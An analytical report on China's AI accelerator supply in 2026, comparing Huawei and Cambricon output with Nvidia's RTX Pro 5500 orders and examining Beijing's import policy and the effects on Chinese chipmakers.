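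The best-known failure was the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei had more success with its own models. In May 2025 its researchers reported that they had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips, at 30 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed. Huawei could evidently train a large model on its own chips, but other companies could not yet count on doing the same.

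Alibaba also fits this pattern, since it designs both its own chips and the next Qwen model, which it said it was training on them. The main endorsement of the 950DT came from the company selling it. Xu said that it had performed very well in tests and that many companies would train models on it from 2027, but in September the 950DT systems were still being tested.

Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip design arm HiSilicon, argued that leading laboratories valued CUDA less than they had two years earlier. As models have become more complicated, these laboratories have had to write more of their own low-level code to run them efficiently. They increasingly use newer programming languages for this, which makes them less dependent on CUDA. The Ascend 950 also supports the way of organising calculations that CUDA depends on, so moving programs to it should be easier. This argument is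 most convincing for companies with many specialist engineers, such as ByteDance, while smaller developers are more likely to use whatever already works.

Users are more positive about domestic chips for inference, and Tencent's managers believe domestic suppliers could fully support it. But Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it, according to Epoch AI. Independent speed tests of the 950PR against an RTX card would be better evidence, but none are publicly known.

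### How many chips in 2026 and 2027?

Forecasts of Chinese output use different methods. Epoch AI modelled Huawei's production from the memory it could obtain, and its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Bloomberg's sources said that Cambricon, the leading start-up, was aiming for about 500,000 accelerators, including up to 300,000 of its two best models. JPMorgan's estimate for Cambricon was lower, based on how many large chips it could get from SMIC. *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026), from the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES, forecast 2.12 million high-end data-centre accelerators for the whole industry, up 136 per cent from 2025.

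| Company | 2026 | Source of the figure | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei | 1.5 million | Epoch AI's model of memory supply | No unit estimate known |
| Cambricon | 500,000 | Company target, from Bloomberg's sources | No target known |
| Cambricon | 300,000 to 350,000 | JPMorgan's estimate of supply from SMIC | 450,000 to 480,000 |
| All Chinese designers | 2.12 million | DIGITIMES's market forecast | No forecast known |

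If Huawei ships 1.5 million and the industry total is right, the other designers will ship about 620,000 between them. Cambricon's target would leave only 120,000 of those for Alibaba, Baidu, Hygon and everyone else. JPMorgan's estimate for Cambricon would leave around 300,000, which seems more realistic. Cambricon's yields are another reason to doubt its target, since 3DTested reports that only one in five dies for its 590 and 690 chips works. DIGITIMES names Hygon among the main suppliers behind Huawei, but there is no known separate public estimate of its output.

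These counts treat a weak chip and a strong one as equal. Nvidia will make about four times as many accelerators as Huawei in 2026, but they will have about 26 times as much computing power in total. Epoch AI compares the two companies' chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2022 that performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. An Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion, so it counts as about half an H100. The older 910C does not directly support these 8-bit calculations, so Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead and counts it as about 0.8 of an H100.

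| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Chips with foreign memory make up a third of the units and more than two-fifths of the computing power. Huawei cannot count on that memory again in 2027. The 950DT figures for 2026 may also be too high, because Xu expected the chip to be available in volume only at the end of the year or early in 2027. Without the 950DT, Huawei's 2026 output would be about 720,000 H100-equivalents.

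This unit ignores memory and software, but it allows a comparison with the October orders for the RTX Pro 5500. Three companies tried to order more computing power from Nvidia in a few weeks than Huawei could make in a year. Each card performs 600 to 900 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.3 to 0.45 of an H100, so three million cards would equal 0.9 to 1.4 million H100s. The result is similar for memory bandwidth. Three million cards would provide about 4.2 million TB/s in total, compared with about 3.9 million from all the Ascends in the table.

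Huawei has split the Ascend 960 into two chips and will launch the training version three quarters early, according to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. That would move the launch from late 2027 to around the start of the year. The chip should be about twice as powerful as the 950, so the same number of units would provide more computing power. But SMIC will make it with the same N+3 process, and an earlier launch does not increase the supply of wafers from SMIC or HBM from CXMT.

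### The case that domestic chips are already good enough

Xu said that Ascend's share of the Chinese market had overtaken Nvidia's, at least in the data Huawei could collect. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that analysts expected the two companies to expand their share of the AI server market considerably. The 950PR has roughly the same 4-bit speed as Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which is more powerful than the 5500, so a Chinese company that can get a 950PR and has the engineers to program it gives up little by choosing it for inference.

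However, market share is a poor measure of chip quality. Washington and Beijing had kept most Nvidia accelerators out of China, so Huawei could have gained share even with a chip that few customers preferred. Market share also excludes unmet demand.

Production is a better sign that the gap is closing. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's unit output will nearly double in 2026. Huawei's output of Ascends with Chinese HBM could rise from 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to around a million in 2028, but that is barely more than its total output for 2026. Chinese HBM would first have to replace the foreign memory that ran out, so Huawei's total output could stay roughly flat for much of the next two years unless it also made many more chips with slower memory.

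Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's advantage in speed per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times by 2027. This gap matters for competition between Chinese and American AI laboratories, but much less for Beijing's decision on the RTX Pro 5500, because Chinese buyers cannot import Nvidia's best chips. They can buy only the weaker Nvidia products that Washington allows, and Huawei can already match some of those.

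### Too few chips, or not good enough?

For inference, the main problem is that Huawei makes too few 950PRs, which have better specifications than the RTX Pro 5500 and cost about the same. This shortage gives Beijing a reason to import Nvidia's card, but only until Chinese factories catch up, which Xu expects to take at least three years. However, Nvidia's card is the better product for companies that cannot easily rewrite their CUDA programs.

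Both a shortage of chips and doubts about their reliability limit the use of Chinese chips for training. Liao expected China to have six or seven leading laboratories within two years, each trying to train models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters on a cluster of roughly 200,000 chips. Together they would need 1.2 to 1.4 million chips, while Huawei's estimated 2026 output of the 950DT would not be enough for two such clusters. Even a laboratory with enough chips would have to trust them with a training run lasting months, despite DeepSeek's experience with R2.

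Beijing has a reason to import stronger chips for work that domestic ones do badly. Analysts gave this explanation for the H200 approvals of July 2026, saying Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). The same explanation does not apply to the RTX Pro 5500, because it is worse for training than the chips Huawei already sells.

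## How many cards could arrive, and what would they do to Chinese chipmakers?

No Chinese buyer was known to have received a commercial delivery of the RTX Pro 5500 by early December 2026, and Nvidia had promised only samples for that month. Chinese chipmakers therefore can't have lost many sales to the card so far. Their losses in 2027 will depend mainly on how many cards Nvidia makes and how many of those go to China. Forecasts range from tens of thousands of cards over a few months to about two million a year.

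### The delivery forecasts

Between September and November the supply forecasts fell while orders kept growing.

| Reported | Orders from China | Expected supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September | Interest from ByteDance in about 1 million | About 500,000 a quarter for China |
| October, by Reuters | More than 6 million, over 3 million of them from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | 5% to 10% of requests; at most 3 million worldwide in 2027 |
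| November, by Bloomberg | About 6 million | Tens of thousands, or about 1%, over the next few months |
| December, by The Information | More than 10 million | 6 million worldwide over one to two years |

The September supply figure has the weakest support because it circulated without confirmation from Nvidia. In October, one of Reuters' sources described what Nvidia had told its partners to expect, and another gave a limit on world production. Stan noted that two of the sources expected Nvidia to give much of its TSMC capacity to Rubin, its next platform for large data centres. Tom's Hardware reports Bloomberg's November forecast, and *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026) reports The Information's December figures.

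The November forecast is much lower than the October one, but the two probably cover different periods. Bloomberg's forecast runs for four months, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia*, so it ends around early March 2027. Nvidia planned to start commercial deliveries in the first quarter, so the forecast includes only about two months of them. Both forecasts could be right, with tens of thousands of cards arriving by March and several hundred thousand by the end of the year.

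The December figure probably does not mean that Nvidia has found more capacity. Six million cards over two years is three million a year, the same as the limit Reuters reported. If Nvidia made them all in one year, supply would be twice that limit.

The percentages are a poor guide to volume because the same shipment fills a smaller share of orders when buyers order more. A shipment of 600,000 cards would fill 10 per cent of orders totalling six million cards, but only 6 per cent if orders totalled ten million.

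The October figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. If China got 300,000 to 600,000 cards and Nvidia made three million, buyers elsewhere would have to take at least 2.4 million. Those buyers can get the RTX Pro 6000, which costs more but is faster and has 96GB of memory. They seem unlikely to want so many of a card with memory slowed to fit US export limits. Nvidia will probably either make far fewer than three million or send China more than 10 per cent of what it ordered.

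### Prices and smaller buyers

Reuters reported a price of about $11,400, or roughly 77,000 yuan. In early October, one Chinese online shop was taking preorders at 89,999 yuan, according to 第一财经's *豪购2万张英伟达GPU，300872，股价大涨* (2026), which estimated a price of 80,000 to 120,000 yuan based on the prices of similar cards.

The price of the older RTX Pro 6000D suggests that the RTX Pro 5500's market value could be near the top of that range. The 6000D has the same memory and bandwidth, and its price in China reportedly doubled after Nvidia stopped making it (권, 2026, *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*). It launched at around 50,000 yuan, so the doubled price would be about 100,000 yuan. If the RTX Pro 5500 fetched as much, a company that bought one for 77,000 yuan could resell it at a profit of more than 20,000 yuan.

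Two smaller companies have published their plans. One of them, Tansun Technology, which sells software and consulting mainly to banks, announced on 9 October that it had agreed to buy 20,000 cards. Its shares closed 12.4 per cent higher that day. 第一财经 put the cost at 1.6 to 2.4 billion yuan, but Tansun had about 508 million yuan in cash at the end of June, according to 财联社's *A股公司购买2万张英伟达GPU，最新回应* (2026).

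In a stock-exchange filing four days later, Tansun said it would fund the purchase with its own money, bank credit and leasing, and withheld the seller's name as a commercial secret, according to 证券时报's *天阳科技拟采购2万张英伟达GPU产品 用于AI应用推理等*. Tansun also warned that short supply and foreign technology controls could delay or reduce the delivery, 권 reported.

Weimob, which provides online shops with sales and marketing software, plans to buy about 5,000 cards, worth roughly $57 million at the price Reuters reported. It wants to use them to generate images and short marketing videos, and intends to rent out spare capacity, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026). Weimob also said the outcome would depend on chip supply and delivery times.

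If only 60,000 cards reached China by March, these two companies' planned purchases would take up more than 40 per cent of them. Nvidia is unlikely to favour the two companies so heavily over ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, so both will probably wait longer or get fewer cards than planned.

### Why buyers order more than they need

Buyers who expect a supplier to ration a product have a reason to order more than they need. Suppose Nvidia has 100 cards and ten customers who each need 20. If they all order 20 and Nvidia divides the cards in proportion to orders, each gets 10. A customer who orders 40 while the others still order 20 gets 18. But if everyone orders 40, each gets 10 again, and total orders have doubled although nobody needs more cards.

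This would be riskier if buyers had to pay deposits or accept every card they ordered, but it is unclear whether Nvidia or its partners required either. But even a company with no use for the cards has a reason to order them, because it could probably resell them at a profit.

The order total may also include some demand twice. Tansun is buying its cards through an unnamed company, which presumably had to order them from someone else, so the same cards could appear in two orders. Tansun also rents computing power to large internet companies and AI developers. If one of those customers ordered cards directly and also planned to rent Tansun's, the total would include both orders.

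Ten million cards would cost $114 billion at $11,400 each, more than nine times Tencent's record capital spending in the third quarter. They would draw 6 gigawatts at full power, not including the rest of the servers or cooling. Chinese companies could not install that many quickly even if Nvidia could make them.

Tencent's budget gives a rough idea of how inflated the orders are. The company had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to one source in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). That would pay for about 390,000 RTX Pro 5500s. If Tencent placed a third of the three companies' orders, it asked for around a million cards, 2.6 times what the budget would cover.

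If the same ratio holds for all six million cards ordered, real demand is about 2.3 million. This estimate is very uncertain, because Tencent's share of the orders is unknown and its 30 billion yuan budget was a minimum. Tencent may also have set that budget expecting to receive only part of its order. But even if buyers ordered ten times what they needed, they would still want 600,000 cards, as many as Nvidia would deliver if it filled 10 per cent of the orders.

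### How the cards compare with Chinese output

The first three volumes in the table below are 1, 5 and 10 per cent of six million orders. The last is the September figure of 500,000 a quarter over a full year. The table compares each volume with estimates of Chinese output in 2026. They are 2.12 million accelerators for the whole industry, including 750,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950PR, and total computing power from Huawei's chips equal to that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s.

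| RTX Pro 5500s | Cost at $11,400 each | Compared with all Chinese accelerators | Compared with Huawei's 950PRs | Compared with Huawei's total computing power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60,000 | $0.7 billion | 3% | 8% | 2–3% |
| 300,000 | $3.4 billion | 14% | 40% | 10–15% |
| 600,000 | $6.8 billion | 28% | 80% | 20–31% |
| 2 million | $22.8 billion | 94% | 267% | 68–102% |

The comparison with the 950PR matters most, because that chip costs about the same and suits the same inference work. If 300,000 cards arrived, Nvidia would be a substantial competitor in this part of the market but a small one in the industry as a whole. If 60,000 arrived, its presence would be negligible in both. Chinese companies will probably make more accelerators in 2027, which would lower the percentages somewhat.

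At two million cards, Nvidia would supply almost as many accelerators as the whole Chinese industry did in 2026. This is the least likely of the four volumes for 2027, because it would require two-thirds of the most cards Nvidia could reportedly make, and China would have to approve and clear all of them.

### The fall in chip shares

Investors had their first chance to react to Liu's story on Monday 28 September. 香港商報's *AI晶片及GPU股下跌 傳内地批准科企採購英偉達先進晶片* linked that day's falls in Hong Kong chip shares to the story. The table shows those falls alongside the wider market. The Hong Kong and US share prices were taken during trading, and the index figures at the close.

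| Share or index | Main business | Change on 28 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iluvatar CoreX | AI accelerators | −10.3% |
| Biren | AI accelerators | −8.2% |
| GigaDevice | Memory chips | −6.3% |
| Innoscience | Power chips | −4.7% |
| Montage | Chips that connect memory to processors | −3.7% |
| AMD | American processors and accelerators | −5.1% |
| Nvidia | American accelerators | +1.7% |
| ChiNext index | Growth companies in Shenzhen | −4.5% |
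| STAR 50 index | Large technology companies in Shanghai | −4.1% |
| Shanghai Composite index | All companies in Shanghai | −1.7% |

Iluvatar and Biren fell by an average of 9.2 per cent, while the three Chinese companies that do not compete with Nvidia's card fell by 4.9 per cent. The difference of about four percentage points is a rough estimate of how much the report hurt the two AI chipmakers.

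Much of the rest had other causes. More than 4,500 mainland shares fell that day, and 马's *超4500只个股下跌！创业板指、科创综指均跌超4%* (2026) reported that a broader index of Shanghai's technology market lost 4.31 per cent. 金融界's *A股收评：创业板指跌4.53%、科创50跌4.06%* (2026) attributed the falls to the approaching National Day holiday, profit-taking after good news on relations with the United States, and selling of expensive technology shares. Three makers of optical parts for data centres each fell more than 7 per cent, although Nvidia's card is no threat to them.

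Chip shares also fell outside China. The Philadelphia index of chip shares was down 3 per cent during trading that day, 每日经济新闻's *美股芯片股多数走低 Arm跌近10% 费城半导体指数跌3%* (2026) reported. Nvidia's shares rose, as they might on good news from China, but the gain looks too large for this card alone to explain. The gain was worth about $85 billion, based on the company's mid-September value of $5.08 trillion, while six million cards would bring in about $66 billion of revenue and much less profit.

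Shares in small Chinese AI chipmakers also move a lot without any news about Nvidia. On 15 September Iluvatar and Biren each rose more than 6 per cent. The main Chinese news was a five-year plan for electronics manufacturing from the industry ministry and the NDRC, according to 郑 (2026), in *多只A股AI芯片公司股价走高*. Earlier in the month Iluvatar had fallen 11.4 per cent when a ban on selling some shares in Moore Threads, a rival, expired. That fall was bigger than the one on 28 September, and foreign competition did not cause it.

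The wider market did not recover before the holiday. The STAR 50 gained 0.9 per cent on 29 September, then lost 2.5 per cent the next day to close at 1,530, below its close on the day of the sell-off, according to 金融界's *A股收评：创业板指跌0.23%，科创50跌2.51%* (2026). By midday on 30 September, Cambricon was down 3 per cent, Moore Threads more than 3 per cent, and MetaX and Enflame more than 4 per cent. *减持公告扎堆，算力芯片板块节前集体调整，芯原股份跌逾10%* (张, 2026) attributes the falls to a wave of planned sales by large shareholders and the end of selling restrictions, rather than to Nvidia.

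In mid-November, Cambricon's shares were heading for a weekly gain of about 22 per cent and Hygon's for 7 per cent as investors worried about tighter US chip controls, China Money Network reported. It's unclear whether Iluvatar and Biren had regained their September prices by then.

The September and November moves suggest that investors see Nvidia's access to China as bad for Chinese chipmakers, but they are weak evidence of how bad. In September investors did not know how many cards companies would order or how few Nvidia could supply, so they may have been reacting partly to a far larger volume than is now likely.

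### Would Chinese companies lose sales?

Nvidia cards don't take sales from Huawei as long as Huawei sells every chip it makes. ByteDance could spend $11,400 on either Huawei's 950PR or Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, but if it buys the Nvidia card, another company in the queue can take the 950PR. Huawei starts to lose sales only when imports exceed the demand left after companies have bought all the Chinese chips they can get.

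If real demand were 2.3 million cards, none of the four volumes in the table would reach that point. If buyers exaggerated tenfold and wanted only 600,000, the first three volumes would still displace no domestic chips, but two million cards would displace about 1.4 million. This calculation assumes that the companies want Nvidia's cards in addition to the Chinese chips they have ordered. If some of them would cancel Chinese orders as soon as their Nvidia cards arrived, Chinese chipmakers would start losing sales sooner.

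Cambricon's accounts support the idea that the strongest Chinese companies can sell whatever they produce. *大跌20%，国产算力被错杀了* (董, 2026) reports that Cambricon held 8.2 billion yuan of inventory in mid-2026, of which only 85 million yuan was finished products. If each finished accelerator was worth 40,000 yuan in the accounts, Cambricon had about 2,100 in stock, or less than three days of sales at 300,000 a year. It had also paid suppliers 2.9 billion yuan in advance, which a company with unsold chips would have little reason to do.

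Huawei's Eric Xu said in September that the company was even limiting sales abroad because of the shortage at home, 정 reported. This suggests Huawei did not expect to lose its Chinese customers to Nvidia, since it would otherwise have been looking for foreign ones.

Imports could still lower Chinese chipmakers' profits without reducing the number of chips they sell. Huawei can raise the price of a 950PR when demand exceeds supply, but if Nvidia's card were plentiful at $11,400, it would limit the increase. For now, Nvidia's card is too scarce to put much pressure on prices.

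### The smaller chipmakers

The risk is greater for companies that have not yet won large customers. Cambricon became profitable after US controls stopped Chinese internet companies from buying Nvidia's best chips. In 2024 one unnamed customer bought 930 million yuan of its products, which made up 79 per cent of its sales that year. 董 argues that Cambricon won this business because it had an accelerator ready to deliver in 2023, before most of its Chinese rivals had a comparable product.

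Other Chinese designers still need an order like that. The table shows their results for the first half of 2026.

| Company | Net result | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cambricon | Profit of 2.31 billion yuan | Chip sales |
| MetaX | Profit of 612 million yuan | Investment gains of 887 million |
| Iluvatar | Profit of 106 million yuan | Investment gains of 760 million |
| Moore Threads, Biren, Enflame | Losses | Costs above revenue |

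Without their investment gains, MetaX and Iluvatar would also have lost money. An internet company that cannot get enough chips has good reason to test an unfamiliar accelerator and spend months adapting its software. If it can get 50,000 Nvidia cards that run its existing programs, it may not bother. A small chip designer could then lose the chance to prove itself, even if Huawei and Cambricon lost no sales.

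Moore Threads is particularly exposed because it has bought so much in advance. Its inventory of 3.55 billion yuan was about twice its revenue for the half-year, and if customers turned to Nvidia, it might have to sell some of that inventory at a discount. However, its revenue had grown 147 per cent in a year, and JD Cloud, the cloud business of the online retailer JD.com, was planning a cluster of 100,000 Moore Threads cards in September, according to 第一财经, the outlet that published 郑's article. An order of that size would more than make up for the harm from a few hundred thousand imported cards.

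Lower share prices could also harm these companies, because a business that loses money often has to sell new shares to pay for development. The fall on 28 September was too small to do this by itself, and it also had other causes. A long decline would be more serious.

### Reliance on CUDA

Nvidia's card could also slow the development of software for Chinese chips. Engineers who move a model to Huawei's CANN software find bugs and write missing code, which makes the move easier for the next company. Companies that buy the RTX Pro 5500 keep using Nvidia's CUDA, so their engineers don't do this work. Huawei would lose sales years later, when customers with many CUDA programs choose Nvidia again.

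Even if Huawei sells every chip it makes in 2027, the Nvidia cards could leave it with fewer companies willing to use its software in 2030, when it hopes to have many more chips to sell. The effect may be strongest among companies such as Weimob, which are building their first clusters and have few engineers to spare for rewriting code.

But Chinese companies already have a lot of Nvidia hardware. SemiAnalysis's estimate implies that there are 750,000 to 1 million restricted chips in the country, all similar to this card or more powerful. Another 60,000 cards would not noticeably deepen the country's reliance on CUDA, and even 300,000 would mostly go to companies that already use it. Large AI developers also still need Chinese chips because Nvidia can't supply enough, so they have to maintain their programs for both.

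The effect on Chinese chipmakers also depends on whether companies use the cards for training or inference. The Information reported in December that ByteDance and other companies had linked many of the cards together in early tests and found that the cards could train small models from scratch. Inference programs are often easier to move between chips than training programs, so using the cards for training would tie developers more closely to CUDA. Training on them would cost more in electricity than training on data-centre chips, which limits how many companies are likely to do it.

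### Imports and future customers

The main argument in favour of imports is that AI companies with enough computing power will grow and have more money to spend on Chinese chips later. Under the same idealised assumptions as for Doubao's traffic, with one token in twenty generated by the model, 300,000 cards could handle about 100 trillion tokens a day, more than half of Doubao's volume in June. Real servers would handle less, but the cards could clearly make a difference to a fast-growing service.

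In November, Chinese AI companies showed how a chip shortage can delay new models. Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next main model after Washington restricted access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot AI warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Sources told Reuters that AI investment by Chinese cloud companies would probably slow, and one expected Tencent's total spending to fall in 2027, according to AsiaOne. Chinese chipmakers depend on that spending. The RTX Pro 5500 would do little for the largest training runs, so it could prevent only part of this slowdown.

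Cambricon's experience weakens this argument, though. Its large customers came to it after they lost access to Nvidia's chips, which suggests that shortages created the demand for its products. An AI company that grows on Nvidia hardware and can keep buying it may never buy from a Chinese chipmaker.

Four people told Reuters that the three largest buyers, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese chips. They were doing so despite the ministry's signal and their own orders for Nvidia's card. The companies had not settled the amounts because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce its new rule. Tencent was considering moving as much as half. Half of its 30 billion yuan budget for Nvidia chips would be 15 billion yuan, enough to buy about 190,000 RTX Pro 5500s.

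Most of the companies likely to gain are established suppliers or belong to the buyers. Tencent may spend more with Enflame, which it backs, and expects Huawei to remain its largest domestic supplier. Alibaba plans to buy more from its own chip unit, T-Head. ByteDance plans to spend more on its own designs and keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon. Reuters' sources did not name Biren, Iluvatar, MetaX or Moore Threads, which would most need a large new customer if Nvidia's cards arrived in large numbers.

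The extra money may raise prices more than production, since Chinese factories already cannot meet demand. Reuters reported that TSMC had also suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers after the new US rules closed one of their routes to its factories. TSMC was steering them towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are far too old for a competitive AI accelerator. Designers that relied on TSMC could therefore have fewer chips to sell in 2027, whether or not Nvidia's cards arrive.

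## Why let this card in while holding back the H200?

If Beijing had only wanted to relieve the shortage of computing power, allowing H200 imports would have been faster. By early November, about 600,000 finished H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. The RTX Pro 5500 will not arrive in commercial quantities until 2027, and numbers will probably be modest. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent will get 150,000 to 300,000 cards between them if Nvidia fills 5 to 10 per cent of their orders, according to DoNews' *2300多亿抢工作站显卡，大厂等它来救急* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the orders.

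The table compares the stockpile with the top of that range and with the full order.

| | 600,000 H200s | 300,000 RTX Pro 5500s | 3 million RTX Pro 5500s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power in H100-equivalents | 600,000 | 90,000–140,000 | 0.9–1.4 million |
| Total memory bandwidth | 2.9 million TB/s | 0.4 million TB/s | 4.2 million TB/s |
| Total memory | 85 million GB | 25 million GB | 252 million GB |
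| Availability | Already built | During 2027 | All the cards Nvidia might make in 2027 |

Releasing the H200s would have given Chinese companies four to seven times as much computing power as 300,000 RTX Pro 5500s, and would have done so months earlier. The H200 is also good at inference, so a shortage of inference chips is no reason to prefer the weaker RTX card.

The July guidance on the H200 is a second difficulty, because officials seemed to have reserved inference for domestic chips. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, since AsiaOne reports only that Beijing wanted firms to "prioritise" Chinese processors for inference. A company that bought every Huawei chip it could get and made up the shortfall with Nvidia cards would arguably still be putting Chinese chips first. But officials are not known to have mentioned such an exception in July.

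No official has explained the choice. Most analysts who have written about Beijing's motives were discussing the H200, so applying their arguments to the RTX Pro 5500 takes some inference.

### Too few Chinese chips

Charu Chanana, an investment strategist at the Danish bank Saxo, called approval of the card pragmatic. In this view, Beijing still wants domestic chips to win but will let companies buy foreign ones while Chinese suppliers can't meet their needs. Wendy Chang, a senior analyst at the German China think tank MERICS, similarly called Beijing's quiet permission for H200 purchases "a reality check for its AI chip ambitions" and expected the government to keep balancing advanced AI against the switch to domestic chips.

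This explains the new card only if the problem is the quantity of Chinese chips rather than their quality. If Beijing admitted Nvidia chips only for work that Chinese chips do badly, it would let in the H200 first and keep out the RTX Pro 5500.

There is good evidence that Chinese chips are in short supply. Benjamin Ho, a strategist at Maybank, said in late November that SMIC was running at 98 per cent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over*). New US rules had by then pushed more buyers towards Chinese chips, but a queue that long probably didn't form in a week.

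A shortage of Chinese chips doesn't explain why Beijing would keep the H200 out. Cao reports in *Why Nvidia’s H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions of China’s Huawei* that, after Washington approved H200 sales, analysts argued Chinese demand was large enough to support growth in both American and domestic chips. If Beijing had accepted this argument, it could have let in both the H200 and the RTX Pro 5500.

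Beijing may have accepted Nvidia chips for inference and rejected them for training. Huawei's inference chips are already sold out, but its training chips are at an earlier stage. The 950DT was due in volume around the end of 2026, with the training version of the Ascend 960 to follow. Data-centre chips stay useful for years, so if 600,000 H200s had entered the mainland that autumn, laboratories might have had much less need for Huawei's new chips just as they went on sale.

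This argument is an inference from Huawei's release dates, and no analyst is known to have made it. If it is correct, Beijing should become stricter with the H200 as the 950DT becomes available. The July guidance is evidence against it, because a government protecting Huawei's training chips would be unlikely to name training as the permitted use for the H200. But the reported cap of fewer than 200,000 chips would still have left Huawei plenty of customers.

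Officials may also have wanted more chips at home because, by early September, they had reason to worry that Chinese companies would lose access to chips abroad. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) described a New York Times investigation of Aivres, the American subsidiary of Inspur, a server maker on a US trade blacklist. Aivres had exported more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia, where they ultimately served customers including ByteDance and Alibaba. Such reports make tighter rules more likely, and Pao wrote that planned talks between the two governments could change the policy.

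Losing access to foreign data centres would deprive Chinese companies of much of their AI computing power. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimated that these data centres supplied about 30 per cent of it, Kok and colleagues reported. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected this foreign capacity to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Replacing that growth alone would take four to six million RTX Pro 5500s, which would still be poor substitutes for the large training clusters that companies rented abroad. Fear of losing foreign capacity could have made officials more willing to accept any extra chips, but H200s would have protected Chinese companies far better against that loss.

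### Would a weaker card create less dependence?

Reuters reported, in an article carried by AsiaOne, that the stockpile in Hong Kong reflected Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology. Beijing might worry less about a card that is poor at large-scale training, though this too is an inference from how companies use the two products.

A laboratory that builds a training cluster from 10,000 H200s also commits itself to Nvidia's links, much of Nvidia's networking, and software tuned for that system. It can't easily replace a tenth of the chips with Huawei's, because all of them have to work on the same calculation at once, and it has to buy from Nvidia again to expand the cluster. A company running inference on separate eight-card servers can send some requests to Nvidia servers and others to Huawei servers, and replace the Nvidia ones gradually. 凤凰网's *英伟达从字节、阿里和腾讯获得价值350亿美元芯片订单*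 (2026) notes that Reuters described the card as a workstation product that Nvidia had not designed for large data-centre clusters.

However, a country's dependence on a supplier can come from the number of chips it buys as well as their type. Several companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while the three largest buyers wanted more than three million of the new cards. Dependence for inference could also do more immediate harm than dependence for training. If a hidden function let someone abroad shut chips down, as the CAC feared with the H20, a company that lost its inference servers would have to take its chatbot offline the same day, while a laboratory that lost its training cluster would release its next model late.

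Beijing's record is another problem for this explanation. The CAC told companies to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, which had the same memory, bandwidth and links as the new card. If officials believed in 2025 that inference cards created little dependence, they had no need to block those orders. They may have changed their minds as Chinese companies came to rely less on CUDA, but there is no known evidence of this.

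Events since September have made dependence on any American chip look riskier. Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, said in November that the main lesson for China was that it could not depend on the goodwill of American corporate leaders. That lesson applies to a workstation card as much as to an H200.

### Controlling who buys and how many

The ministry asked companies how many cards they wanted and what they would use them for, which is the information it would need to set limits. Approving purchases one company at a time would let it start with small quantities, favour certain uses and refuse later orders once Huawei had more chips to sell.

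Beijing had already licensed H200 imports case by case, as James (2026) explained in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Domino Theory's *Nvidia's H200 is headed to Chinese military firms* described the earlier approval of some orders as a middle road between refusing the chip and opening the market.

No one is known to have given this reason for the signal on the RTX Pro 5500, and it is unclear whether the ministry has set any limits for the card. Two days after Liu's story, the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026) noted in *中国或将对英伟达开放市场* that approval might apply to many companies or only to certain buyers and uses.

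If Beijing objected mainly to imports it could not track and control, that would explain why it blocked the RTX 5090D V2 in May but welcomed the closely related RTX Pro 5500 in September. Shops sold the 5090D V2 as a gaming card, so officials could not easily tell a gamer's purchase from a data centre's. The Pro 5500 is going largely to companies that have told the ministry how many they want.

The ability to limit imports would not explain why Beijing held back the H200. That chip is expensive, its buyers are well known, and both governments license it, so no Nvidia product is easier to ration. Officials could have released the stockpile at 10,000 chips a month and stopped at any time. Being able to limit imports probably made it easier for the ministry to approve the new card, but the ministry must have had some other reason for wanting to.

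The ministry may also have less control over how companies use the cards than the process suggests. It can count cards at the border, but it would have to inspect data centres to check their use after that. Weimob intends to rent out its spare capacity, and its customers could use the cards for almost anything. ByteDance has reportedly tried linking the cards together for training.

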